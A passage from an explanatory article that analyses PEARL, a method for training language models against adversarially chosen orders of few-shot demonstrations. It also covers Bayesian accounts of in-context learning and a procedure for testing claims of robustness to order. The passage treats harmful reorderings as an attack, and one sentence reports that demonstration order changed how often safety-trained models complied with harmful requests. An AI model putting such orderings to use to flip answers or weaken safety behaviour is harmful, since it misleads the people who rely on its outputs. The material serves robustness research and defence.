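Training may not converge even with a capable adversary. The P-Net may learn to put the most relevant demonstration first. As the language model adapts to that order, it may get worse at handling prompts where that demonstration comes last, and the P-Net may then move it there.

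A game with two numbers shows how this happens. One player controls θ and wants the product θφ to be small, while the other controls φ and wants it to be large. The balance point is θ = φ = 0. If they start at θ = 1 and φ = 0 and both follow their gradients with a step size of 0.1, they move to (1, 0.1), then (0.99, 0.2), and circle the balance point while slowly drifting outwards. After 100 steps they are 1.64 units away from it, up from 1 at the start. But the average of their positions over the first full circle is only about 0.06 from the balance point.

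Sagawa and colleagues prove a convergence result for group DRO that has the same feature: it applies to the average of the model's weights over all steps, not to the final weights. It also requires a convex loss. Under those conditions, the expected error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps, so halving it takes four times as many steps. The bound grows with the number of groups. Going from 4 groups to 120 would require at least 900 times as many steps for the same bound, and if each order were a group, ten demonstrations would give more than 3.6 million groups. Their method shifts weight between groups gradually. They found that an earlier algorithm, which always trained on the group with the highest loss, was unstable in some settings.

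None of this theory covers PEARL, because its losses are non-convex for both networks. The published pseudocode runs "until convergence", but training stops after two passes. Short training may help, since it leaves less time for cycling and memorizing the answers. A developer could detect cycling by looking for swings in worst-order scores between checkpoints, and could respond by updating the P-Net more often or averaging the language model's weights over several checkpoints.

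Finally, a model can become insensitive to order by learning to ignore its demonstrations, which makes them useless. On tasks that it can already do without them, this may be the easiest way to lower the worst-order loss. Its scores would then stop improving as demonstrations are added. Chen and colleagues' trained models did improve on average with more demonstrations, which suggests that they were still using them.

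## What worst-order training achieved

Chen and colleagues tested PEARL in two experiments. In the first, they trained a small transformer from scratch to infer linear functions from examples. In the second, they fine-tuned existing language models and tested them on four tasks that weren't in the training data. In both experiments, PEARL had better worst-order scores than ordinary training. The second is much stronger evidence, because the first experiment's baseline did worse than a model that ignores its input.

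### Linear functions

Each prompt in the first experiment contains k examples of an unknown function f(x) = w·x, followed by a new input for which the model has to predict the function's output. Both w and x are lists of d numbers drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. The transformer follows the GPT-2 design, with 12 layers and internal vectors of 256 numbers. The P-Net is as large as BERT-base, which makes it several times larger than the model it attacks. The baseline is ordinary training on prompts that gradually get longer.

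The score is the squared error divided by d, so lower is better, and the worst order is the one with the highest error. The last two columns are this reference's own calculations of the lowest average error any method could reach if d were 10 or 20.

| Examples | Baseline: average, worst | PEARL: average, worst | Best possible, d = 10 | Best possible, d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.45, 2.67 | 0.86, 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
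| 4 | 1.20, 3.34 | 0.79, 1.11 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1.28, 5.03 | 0.87, 1.33 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

A model that always answers zero has an expected score of 1 in every order, because the expected square of w·x is d. A better method is minimum-norm least squares, which picks the shortest list of weights ŵ that fits all the examples. The order of the examples makes no difference to it. With k examples it recovers the part of w that lies in k of the d directions and sets the rest to zero, so for k up to d its expected score is

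$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[((w-\hat w)\cdot x)^2]}{d} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert w-\hat w\rVert^2}{d} = 1-\frac{k}{d}$$

No method can do better on average, because the examples contain no information about the remaining directions.

At every prompt length, even the baseline's average error is higher than that of always answering zero. PEARL's average errors are below 1, but its worst-order errors with four and five examples are above 1.

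How close PEARL comes to the best possible score depends on d, which Chen and colleagues don't give. The instructions published with their code list scripts only for the language tasks. But if 0.79 is at least 1 − 4/d, d is at most 19, or perhaps 20 allowing for chance in the test. With 20 dimensions, PEARL would be almost optimal with three and four examples and clearly worse than optimal with five. With 10, it would be well short of optimal at all three lengths.

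The baseline's errors suggest that it memorized its training data. A model that answers with the weights of an unrelated function scores 2 on average. The training set had 40,000 functions, and 500,000 steps of 128 prompts make 64 million prompts, so the model trained on each function about 1,600 times. If the examples for each function also stayed the same throughout, PEARL's reorderings would have made the prompts harder to memorize, but so would random shuffling. The experiment has no shuffled baseline, so it doesn't show whether choosing harmful orders helped. Oddly, the researchers picked the best checkpoint on validation data and still ended up above 1, although an untrained model that outputs values near zero would score about 1.

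Chen and colleagues write that the baseline's drop from average to worst grew from 74.6% with three examples to 84.1% with four. In their table, however, the baseline's worst error is 84%, 178% and 293% above its average with three, four and five examples. The 74.6% seems to be the five-example gap divided by the worst error instead of the average. PEARL's worst error is 7%, 41% and 53% above its average, so it is much less sensitive to order than this baseline. Part of the difference could come from cautious predictions, though, since answers that are all close to zero can't change much when the order changes.

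A causal transformer doesn't have to be this sensitive to order. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) tested one on logistic regression, where the model predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, with 20 examples in the prompt. The predictions hardly changed across ten orders for each of 60 test cases, and they stayed close to those of an ideal predictor. The task is different, but the result suggests that the large errors of PEARL's baseline came from its training, not the causal mask.

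### Llama 3 on four new tasks

In the second experiment, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on 13 tasks and tested on four others: CommonsenseQA (questions about everyday knowledge), CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable), and the two tasks from the original attack, Curiosity-based Dialog and TellMeWhy. Each test set is supposed to have 100 items. All scores are ROUGE-L, which is close to accuracy for one-word answers.

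Chen and colleagues compared PEARL with ordinary training, shuffling at every step, InfoAC and mixup. Their version of mixup draws several different sets of demonstrations for each item and averages the losses. The table shows averages over the four tasks, and the worst-order scores come from an exhaustive search.

| Training | 2 demonstrations: average, worst | 3 demonstrations: average, worst | 4 demonstrations: average, worst | Gap with 4 |
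|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.3, 49.4 | 57.8, 38.3 | 59.7, 30.6 | 29.1 |
| Shuffling | 57.2, 48.6 | 56.1, 39.7 | 57.7, 31.8 | 25.9 |
| Mixup | 53.5, 44.4 | 55.3, 39.8 | 56.0, 32.4 | 23.6 |
| InfoAC | 55.7, 47.6 | 56.3, 39.5 | 58.6, 33.0 | 25.6 |
| PEARL | 62.9, 56.4 | 63.1, 46.9 | 63.1, 39.6 | 23.5 |

Chen and colleagues report an average of 57.5 for shuffling with two demonstrations, but the scores on the four tasks average 57.2, and 57.2 also fits the small drop they list beside the reported average.

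PEARL has the highest average and worst-order scores at every length. With four demonstrations, its worst-order score is 9.0 points above that of ordinary training and 6.6 points above that of InfoAC, the next best. But the PEARL-trained model still loses 37% of its average score in the worst order, compared with 49% after ordinary training.

A worst-order score can rise because the model is better in every order or because the order matters less. With two demonstrations, 5.6 of PEARL's 7.0-point gain over ordinary training come from a higher average score and 1.4 from a smaller gap between the average and worst-order scores. With four, 3.4 of the 9.0 points come from the higher average and 5.6 from the smaller gap. PEARL shrinks the gap by a similar proportion each time (18% with two demonstrations, 17% with three and 19% with four).

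With three and four demonstrations, mixup shrinks the gap between average and worst-order scores just as much as PEARL does. With three, the gap is 15.5 points for mixup, 16.2 for PEARL and 16.4 for shuffling. So in these results, PEARL's main advantage over the simpler methods is its higher average. PEARL also still loses the smallest share of its average score under the worst order. With four demonstrations, mixup loses 42% and shuffling loses 45%.

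Chen and colleagues present mixup and PEARL as a contrast between training on the average loss and training on the highest. But the two methods also differ in what they vary, since mixup changes which demonstrations appear and PEARL changes only their order. InfoAC may also be at a disadvantage because all the test tasks here are new, whereas Xiang and colleagues originally trained and tested the model on the same task.

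Much of PEARL's lead in average score comes from the dialogue task. With four demonstrations, PEARL scores 69.2 on it, ordinary training 62.9 and shuffling 57.3. Without the dialogue task, PEARL's lead over shuffling with four demonstrations shrinks from 5.4 to 3.3 points on average and from 7.8 to 5.7 in the worst order. Shuffled copies also lowered accuracy in the comparison by Chu and colleagues, after eight times as many training steps. Extra steps can't explain shuffling's lower score on the dialogue task, because Chen and colleagues reshuffled the demonstrations without adding copies. On CommonsenseQA, shuffling raised the average from 61.3 to 63.3.

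On CoLA, PEARL and shuffling have the same worst-order score with three demonstrations (56.0) and with four (52.0). On TellMeWhy with four demonstrations, PEARL's worst-order score is 5.5 points above that of ordinary training, but its average is a point lower.

### Why the average also rose

With two demonstrations, where only two orders exist, training against harmful orders raised the average score by a surprising 5.6 points. Making the worse order less harmful explains only part of the gain, because the better order also improved, from about 65 with ordinary training to about 69 with PEARL. These two scores are calculated as twice the average minus the worst score.

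Chen and colleagues suggest that a strong model learns more from difficult orders than from random ones. They noticed that training loss levelled off within the first of two passes through the data, so the model may have had little left to learn from easy examples. This is plausible, but PEARL also passes demonstrations through a matrix that may blend them slightly, which adds noise to the model's input. Such noise can improve performance on new tasks by making the training answers harder to memorize.

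The simplest check is to test both models with one demonstration. Only one order is then possible, so any lead PEARL has can't come from handling order better. If PEARL is still about five points ahead, most of its higher average is a general effect of the training.

A second control would keep the whole procedure but give the Sinkhorn step random scores in place of the P-Net's. The language model would see equally blended demonstrations, but in orders not chosen to be harmful. If its average rose as much, the blending would be the likely cause. A third control would drop the P-Net, draw four random orders for each training item and train on the one with the highest loss. This takes a few extra model runs per item, which is practical with only 1,950 training items, and would show whether a trained adversary finds anything that a small random search misses.

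### Other models

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison between PEARL and ordinary training on four other models. The table shows the results with four demonstrations.

| Model | Ordinary: average, worst | PEARL: average, worst | Gap: ordinary, PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 66.7, 50.4 | 68.3, 57.1 | 16.3, 11.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 65.0, 46.5 | 67.2, 52.5 | 18.5, 14.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 58.9, 19.9 | 60.5, 31.6 | 39.0, 28.9 |
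| Llama 2 13B | 65.8, 33.2 | 66.4, 40.2 | 32.6, 26.2 |

The gap shrinks by 20% to 31%, while the averages rise by only 0.6 to 2.2 points. These models are therefore clearer evidence than Llama 3 that PEARL makes order matter less. But Chen and colleagues didn't test shuffling, mixup or InfoAC on them, so we don't know how much of the improvement a simpler method would have produced.

The results vary more across individual tasks. PEARL has the higher worst-order score in 47 of 60 comparisons, the lower in 10 and the same in 3, counting prompts with two to five demonstrations, or two to four for the larger Llama 2. Five of the ten losses are on Gemma, and four of those five are on the dialogue task. PEARL's average there is also lower at every number of demonstrations, for example 60.7 against 71.4 with four. A gain on TellMeWhy offsets this, where Gemma's worst-order score with four demonstrations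 rises from 32.9 to 45.2.

The same training raised Llama 3's dialogue average by 6.3 points with four demonstrations and lowered Gemma's by 10.7. The use of ROUGE-L may partly explain the drop, since a model can lose many points by changing its style of reply without getting worse at conversation. The gains on this task may also reflect only a change in style.

Chen and colleagues rank the Llama models as the most sensitive to order, followed by Gemma and then Mistral. Li and colleagues measured how much accuracy over a whole test varied with order and found a similar difference between two of these models, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 1.6 points for Gemma 7B. But the ranking reverses for the smaller models, with 1.5 points for the 3-billion-parameter Llama and 2.2 for Gemma 2B, so a model's family is a poor guide to its sensitivity.

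### From 8 to 64 demonstrations

PEARL trained Llama 3 on prompts with five demonstrations and at most 512 tokens. Chen and colleagues also tested the model with 8 to 64 demonstrations, in prompts of up to 8,000 tokens.

| Demonstrations | Ordinary: average, worst | PEARL: average, worst | Relative gain in worst score | Gap: ordinary, PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 61.8, 21.3 | 66.5, 29.7 | 39% | 40.5, 36.8 |
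| 16 | 66.9, 21.3 | 70.5, 26.3 | 24% | 45.6, 44.2 |
| 32 | 67.4, 19.3 | 70.0, 26.4 | 36% | 48.1, 43.6 |
| 64 | 68.1, 20.6 | 70.4, 28.2 | 37% | 47.5, 42.2 |

Chen and colleagues report in their abstract performance gains of up to 40% in this setting. That is the relative gain in the worst-order score with eight demonstrations, which rose 8.4 points, from 21.3 to 29.7. The average score rose by 7.6%. Relative gains are larger in this table than with two to four demonstrations mainly because the baseline's worst-order score is so low. A low baseline also explains the largest relative gain in the study, 59% (11.7 points) for the smaller Llama 2 with four demonstrations.

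PEARL shrinks the gap by 3% to 11% on these longer prompts, compared with 17% to 19% on the shorter ones. The protection therefore carries over to prompts much longer than those used in training, but it is weaker.

The gains are also uneven. With 64 demonstrations, PEARL raises the worst-order score by 8.0 points on CommonsenseQA, 11.2 on the dialogue task and 10.9 on CoLA, but only from 8.0 to 8.1 on TellMeWhy. The trained model is still highly vulnerable to bad orders. On CoLA with 32 demonstrations, it scores 70.6 on average but 12.0 in the worst order. CoLA answers are essentially right or wrong, so nearly nine in ten items had at least one order that produced a wrong answer.

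Chen and colleagues must have computed these worst-order scores from a sample of orders, but they don't report the sample's size or how they drew it. Trying every order of eight demonstrations on 400 items would take about 16 million runs for each model, and 64 demonstrations have about 10^89 orders. The published instructions list the script for these tests under the heading "Inference on All Permutations", which can't be literally true.

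The comparison between the two models is still fair if both faced the same orders, or at least the same number of them. But the true worst-order scores are almost certainly lower than those in the table, so we can't compare the table's scores directly with the exhaustive results for shorter prompts. After ordinary training, the worst score stays between 19 and 21 as the number of demonstrations grows from 8 to 64. Testing the same number of orders at every length would explain this, if that is what the researchers did, because having more possible orders doesn't by itself lower the worst score among a fixed number of them.

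### Fewer demonstrations for the same score

Chen and colleagues also claim that a PEARL model needs a quarter to half as many demonstrations as an ordinarily trained model to reach the same average score. The table above roughly supports this. PEARL with 8 demonstrations (66.5) nearly matches ordinary training with 16 (66.9), and PEARL with 16 (70.5) beats ordinary training with 64 (68.1).

This measure makes small differences look large when extra demonstrations add little. Going from 16 demonstrations to 64 raises the ordinarily trained model's score by only 1.2 points, so any method that improved answers by 1.2 points in general would appear to save three quarters of the demonstrations. PEARL also gains less from extra demonstrations. Going from 2 to 64 raises its average by 7.5 points and the baseline's by 10.8, so PEARL's lead falls from 5.6 points to 2.3. This is possibly because the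 PEARL model relies less on its demonstrations, and a test without any would help to check this.

### The best order, and a different set of test items

Training for the worst case could make a model worse in the best case, so Chen and colleagues also compared scores under the best order for each item. With two demonstrations, PEARL's best-order score averaged 68.8 over the four tasks, against 64.1 for ordinary training. With five, it averaged 89.3, against 86.8. Their table shows a lower best-order score for PEARL on TellMeWhy with three demonstrations (66.9 against 70.3) and with four (79.5 against 79.7), although they state that it was higher on every task and with every number of demonstrations.

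The best-order scores are inconsistent with the average and worst-order scores. PEARL's best score on CoLA with two demonstrations is 70.3 and its average is 71.0, but a best score can't be below an average over the same items. For ordinary training on CommonsenseQA with two demonstrations, which have only two possible orders, an average of 58.0 and a worst score of 54.0 imply a best score of 62.0, but the table lists 68.8.

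The number of test items probably explains this. All 16 best-order scores on CommonsenseQA and CoLA are multiples of 1/64, apart from rounding. For example, 68.8% is 44 out of 64 and 70.3% is 45 out of 64. This test therefore seems to have used 64 items per task instead of 100. The tests of the other four models seem to have used yet another number. Their 60 worst-order scores on the same two tasks are all even whole numbers, as we would expect with 50 items, but this would be extremely unlikely with 100.

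If we accept the mismatch, we can use the best-order scores to roughly estimate the attack success rate, which Chen and colleagues don't report for the fine-tuned language models. For items scored as right or wrong, this rate equals the best score minus the worst. With four demonstrations, the estimate falls from 43% to 31% on CommonsenseQA and from 32% to 29% on CoLA. These estimates count items that the model always gets wrong as failed attacks.

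### How certain the gains are

Chen and colleagues report no error bars or repeated training runs. We can estimate part of the uncertainty from the number of test items. Scores between 0 and 100 have a standard deviation of at most 50 points. If the two models' scores on the same item were unrelated, the difference between their four-task averages would have a standard error of at most 3.5 points with 100 items per task and 5 points with 50. The actual standard error should be smaller, because the two models tend to score low on the same items.

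By this cautious standard, Llama 3's 9.0-point gain in the worst order with four demonstrations is probably real, while the 3.4-point gain in the average could be due to chance. The estimate leaves out variation between training runs. Fine-tuning for 246 steps can produce noticeably different models depending on the data order and the random starting values of the added weights, and PEARL's second network adds more randomness. Running each method three or more times would show how much this variation matters.

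The strongest statistical evidence for PEARL is that it improved the four-task worst-order score of all five language models. If PEARL had no effect, all five would improve by chance one time in 32. All five also improved at every prompt length, but those results come from the same trained models and probably many of the same test items, so they add less evidence than independent results would.

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication. Promptfoo's *ICL Permutation Exploit*, an entry in a testing company's catalogue of attacks, lists the affected models from the study and states that it does not claim independent reproduction. *Simple Permutations Can Fool Llama*, the 2024 workshop paper in which Chen and colleagues first described the method, reports similar experiments from an overlapping team. Dong and colleagues discuss PEARL as an attack related to their own on tables,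 but they don't include the P-Net among the five attacks they compare with theirs or test PEARL as a defence. A replication on Llama 3 would take fairly little compute, since one training run fits on a single graphics card and testing 400 items in all 24 orders of four demonstrations takes 9,600 runs of the model.

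## How far behaviour set by the prompt can be relied on

A developer can get a model to label reviews by fine-tuning it or by putting demonstrations in the prompt. With demonstrations, the model infers the task anew from each prompt, so each ordering in effect creates a separate classifier, and testing one order covers only one of them. Training can make these classifiers behave more alike, but even after PEARL training, Llama 3 scored 37% below its average when four demonstrations were in their worst order.

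Demonstrations can also affect behaviour learned in training. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, found that the order of mixed demonstrations changed how often some safety-trained models complied with harmful requests, though one model's compliance stayed low throughout.

When reordering the demonstrations changes a model's answer, the change is an error only if the order carried no information, so we consider that case first.

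### Demonstrations as independent draws

Suppose a user picks reviews at random and labels them all by the same rule. The labelled reviews are independent draws from one task, and any particular set of them is equally probable in every order. Statisticians call such a sequence exchangeable. A predictor that assumes independent draws and follows the rules of probability must ignore their order. If θ stands for the unknown task, here the labelling rule, then

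$$P(y\mid D,x)=\int P(y\mid x,\theta)\,P(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta, \qquad P(\theta\mid D)\propto P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)$$

The predictor starts with a prior P(θ) over possible tasks, weights each task by how well it explains the demonstrations, and averages the tasks' answers. Each demonstration multiplies a task's weight by one factor, so the order of the demonstrations makes no difference. For example, if all biases of a coin are equally likely at the start, the probability that the next flip is heads after h heads in n flips is (h + 1)/(n + 2). After three heads and one tail, in any order, this probability is 67%.

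Bruno de Finetti proved in 1929 that, under mild conditions, any predictor that treats a sequence as exchangeable makes the same predictions as Bayesian inference with some prior. Several theories explain in-context learning as Bayesian inference about a hidden task. If a model did exactly that with independent demonstrations, their order couldn't change its answer. Researchers measured order effects in 2021, which rules out this exact version of the theories.

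A predictor can ignore the order of its context without being Bayesian. Suppose it gives heads a probability of 90% after an even number of flips and 10% after an odd number. The order of past flips doesn't affect its predictions, but it gives heads-then-tails a probability of 81% and tails-then-heads 1%, so it doesn't treat the sequence as exchangeable. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) uses the term "conditional permutation invariance" for the weaker property of giving the same prediction when the context is reordered. Set-LLM's architecture guarantees this weaker property but doesn't guarantee Bayesian inference.

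### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested another consequence of exchangeability, the martingale property:

$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid Z_{1:n})=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid Z_{1:n})$$

Z₁ to Zₙ are the observations in the prompt, and the equation must hold for every later step k. Suppose a model has seen 50 flips and gives heads a probability of 30%. It then generates 20 more flips itself and predicts the next one. Any single run may end with a higher or lower prediction, but the average over many runs should still be 30%, because the generated flips contain no information about the coin. An average of 40% would mean the model had changed its prediction without new evidence.

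Falck and colleagues illustrate the harm with a drug trial in which a company knows the results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a model to fill in the rest. The order of the patients is arbitrary, but the forecast could depend on which patient's result the model fills in first. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) raises the same objection to simulated people in social science, since researchers generate them in an arbitrary order.

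The models tested included Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After 50 coin flips, most models passed the test over the next 25 flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more common over the next 100. In the main test with numbers drawn from a normal distribution, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on short texts about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

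Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. The failures over long sequences are their weaker evidence because, as they acknowledge, small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step has a 22% chance of making at least one error within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. The study also used synthetic data, and newer models have replaced all of those it tested. Reordering the demonstrations is a more direct test for few-shot prompts, but the study's martingale test adds evidence that a model's predictions can drift even without reordering.

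### Nearly Bayesian predictions

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects refute exact Bayesian inference, but argue that a model can still predict almost as well as a Bayesian. They measure how much the order effects cost. Let b be the Bayesian prediction, q_π the model's prediction in order π, and q̄ its average prediction over orders. KL(b‖q) is the extra loss to expect from using q when b is correct. Then

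$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\,[KL(b\,\|\,q_\pi)] = KL(b\,\|\,\bar q) + J, \qquad J\ge 0$$

J is the extra loss from using one order instead of averaging predictions over all of them. In an eight-shot test on 1,200 MMLU questions, Qwen2.5-7B's loss was 0.7235 for a single random order and 0.7212 for the average prediction over 16 orders, a difference of only 0.0023. Accuracy was about 70% either way. Averaging over orders gave larger reductions when models answered questions from retrieved documents, lowering the loss per token by 0.104 for Qwen2.5-7B and by 0.010 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

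Because J is an average over orders, a low value doesn't protect against an attacker. Suppose the Bayesian probability of "Positive" is 55%, and a model gives 62% in one order and 48% in another. Its average is exactly right, and J is only 0.010, but an attacker can still change the model's answer from "Positive" to "Negative" by choosing the second order. Chlon and colleagues report that among the 359 questions the averaged prediction got wrong, 40 had at least one order that gave the right answer. They don't report how many of the correctly answered questions had at least one order that gave a wrong answer, which is the number an attacker could exploit.

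Another reply is that models do something close to Bayesian inference but give recent evidence more weight. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, describe this with running counts of heads and tails, multiplying both counts by a factor γ before adding each new flip. If γ is 1, all flips count equally. If γ is 0.9 and both counts start at one, the probability of heads is 65% after heads, heads, heads, tails and 71% after tails, heads, heads, heads. Values of γ below 1 fitted the models' predictions better than a γ of 1 did.

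*Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2025) found the same pattern with dice and normally distributed numbers. But both studies fitted γ to sequences whose source changed halfway. The coin in Gupta's study, for example, went from 75% heads to 25% after 50 flips. A Bayesian who allowed for such a change would also give recent flips more weight, so these fits don't show that the models would discount old evidence from a constant source.

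More recent studies support the view that the models are roughly but not reliably Bayesian. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models sequences of 100 flips. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little in smaller models and too much in larger ones. Small models also gave visibly different predictions when the same flips arrived in one prompt instead of one per turn. Fixing the order therefore doesn't ensure that the same evidence has the same effect.

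In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. They interpret the settled probabilities as a stable belief, but stability didn't improve the answers. On CommonsenseQA, Llama 3.1 8B was 50% accurate this way, compared with 78% when asked once. Fine-tuning the model to match its early predictions to its later ones reduced the drift, and the fine-tuned model was 77% to 78% accurate when the prompt included a few sample answers. Kim and colleagues note that coherent predictions can still be badly calibrated.

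### When order should matter

Full invariance to order would be a fault, because a model that ignored order could not tell which information was current. In a conversation, "Book a table for Monday" followed by "Make it Tuesday" should produce a booking for Tuesday. In a customer's file, the last address is usually the current one. A later demonstration may also correct an earlier one, for example when a company changes its definition of an urgent complaint.

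Chlon and colleagues tested this by restarting the position numbers at the beginning of each demonstration, which hides its place in the sequence. On a task with independent demonstrations, the variance across orders fell by a factor of 21, and the loss rose only from 0.616 to 0.636. On a task where the first demonstration had a special meaning, the loss rose from 0.12 to 0.66, which means the probability of the right answer fell from about 88% to 52%. The model had not been trained with these position numbers, which may explain some of the damage, but the small increase on the first task suggests that most of it came from losing the order.

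A prompt writer can avoid relying on order by stating in the text what the order would convey. If each record has a date, or a correction names the example it replaces, even an order-invariant model can identify the current one. A developer who trains on shuffled demonstrations should also test the model on corrections and dated records, to check that it hasn't learned to ignore meaningful order.

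### Counting labels across 2,000 texts

Order also matters when a model has to summarize many separate items. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave fifteen models collections of up to 2,000 short texts and asked which of two labels was more common, for example whether most reviews were positive or negative. The texts were easy to classify, since the researchers kept only those that two test models had labelled correctly one at a time. In the main experiment, 1,100 texts had the majority label and 900 had the other.

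The researchers put the same texts in seven arrangements, including a random one and ones with the majority label at the beginning, middle or end. Every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between its best and worst arrangement. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a gap of 40 points and averaged 82% accuracy, while Gemma 4 26B and Llama 4 Maverick had gaps of about 90 points. Models generally did best with the majority label at the beginning, and more than half did worst with it in the middle. Two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.7, gave too few valid answers for their gaps to be very informative.

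Comparing the best and worst of seven arrangements exaggerates the gap somewhat. Each arrangement other than the random one had 30 runs per model, so a model with 60% accuracy in every arrangement would show a gap of a little over 20 points by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the largest gaps, and the consistent advantage of putting the majority first also suggests that the order has a real effect.

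One cause may be that the models read only some of the texts. Most of their written reasoning mentioned fewer than a quarter of the 2,000 texts. In 72% of the wrong answers that the researchers read by hand, the reasoning mainly listed texts from the beginning and typically stopped within the first 200. A model that judged only the first 200 texts would be right about 92% of the time if the order were random and every time if the majority came first, but never if the majority came in the middle or at the end. Testing it only on shuffled texts would hardly reveal that it ignored 90% of its input. Partial reading may not fully explain the effect, though, because order still mattered with 100 texts, when the reasoning mentioned nearly all of them.

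The researchers tried three changes to the prompt on three of the models. One emphasized that the model should process every text, another suggested counting in groups and adding up the results, and the third had the model write its own instructions first. None improved accuracy consistently, and large gaps remained. A more reliable solution is to have the model classify each text separately and count the labels with ordinary software. This takes 2,000 runs instead of one, but the order of the texts can't affect the count.

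### Testing a claim of order robustness

A claim that a model is robust to order should state which orders the testers tried and how they chose them. The following procedure makes such claims comparable:

1. Fix the set of legitimate orders before testing. If one demonstration corrects another, exclude every order that puts the correction first.
2. With up to five demonstrations, test all legitimate orders. There are at most 120.
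3. With more demonstrations, test a random sample of orders and also search for harmful ones.
4. Report the average-order score, the worst-order score and accuracy together. A consistency rate alone can reward a model for repeating a wrong answer.
5. Repeat one order as many times as there are orders in the sample, to measure how often the model fails by chance.
6. After training a model to resist harmful orders, run a new search on it. The orders that worked on the original model may no longer be its weak points.

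A random sample gives a good estimate of the average but says little about the worst order. The formula for random search also works in reverse. Setting (1 − q)^k, the probability that k random orders all succeed, to 5% gives the largest share of failing orders, q, that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

$$q = 1-0.05^{1/k}$$

With 20 orders, q is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%.

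| Orders sampled without a failure | Share of orders that could still fail | Number out of the 40,320 orders of eight demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 5,600 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1,200 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 400 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 120 |

### An eight-shot email classifier

Suppose a company prompts a model with eight demonstrations to classify customer emails as "urgent" or "routine". A supplier offers a hardened version of the model and claims that it removes three quarters of the failures caused by the order of the demonstrations. The figures are invented.

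The company tests both models on 200 labelled emails. The sixth demonstration corrects the second, so it has to come later, which leaves 20,160 valid orders, half of all possible orders. The company draws 20 of these at random and also runs one order 20 times.

It then searches for a harmful order for each email that the model got right in all 20 sampled orders. The search starts from the order in which the model gave the right answer the lowest probability. It tries every legitimate swap of two demonstrations, keeps the most damaging one, and repeats this twice. This takes at most 84 runs per email. A failure that the search finds counts only if the model also gets the email wrong in at least four of five reruns.

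| Emails out of 200 | Original model | Hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| Right, average over 20 orders | 174 | 180 |
| Right in the worst of the 20, same order for all emails | 166 | 177 |
| Right in all 20 repeats of one order | 170 | 176 |
| Right in all 20 orders | 136 | 168 |
| Still right in the harmful orders found for the original model | 104 | 162 |
| Still right after a new search on each model | 104 | 140 |

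Changing the order causes more failures than repeating it. The difference is 170 − 136 = 34 emails for the original model and 176 − 168 = 8 for the hardened one, which is 76% smaller. The supplier's claim therefore holds for random orders. It also seems to hold if the company only reuses the harmful orders it found for the original model, because the difference then falls from 66 emails to 14.

The new search finds harmful orders for another 28 emails, so the difference for the hardened model is 36 emails, a reduction of only 45% from 66. Testing the 20 random orders couldn't have ruled this out. For any one of the 168 emails that passed them, up to about 2,800 of the 20,160 orders could still fail. That limit applies to each email separately, and a limit that held for all 168 at once would be about a third of the orders.

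The hardened model's accuracy is 90% on average, 88.5% in the worst of 20 orders shared by all emails, and 70% when a search chooses a separate order for each email. If the demonstrations stay in one fixed file, the company can test that file's order directly. The 70% figure is relevant if outsiders can rearrange the demonstrations for each email, and a more thorough search might lower it further.
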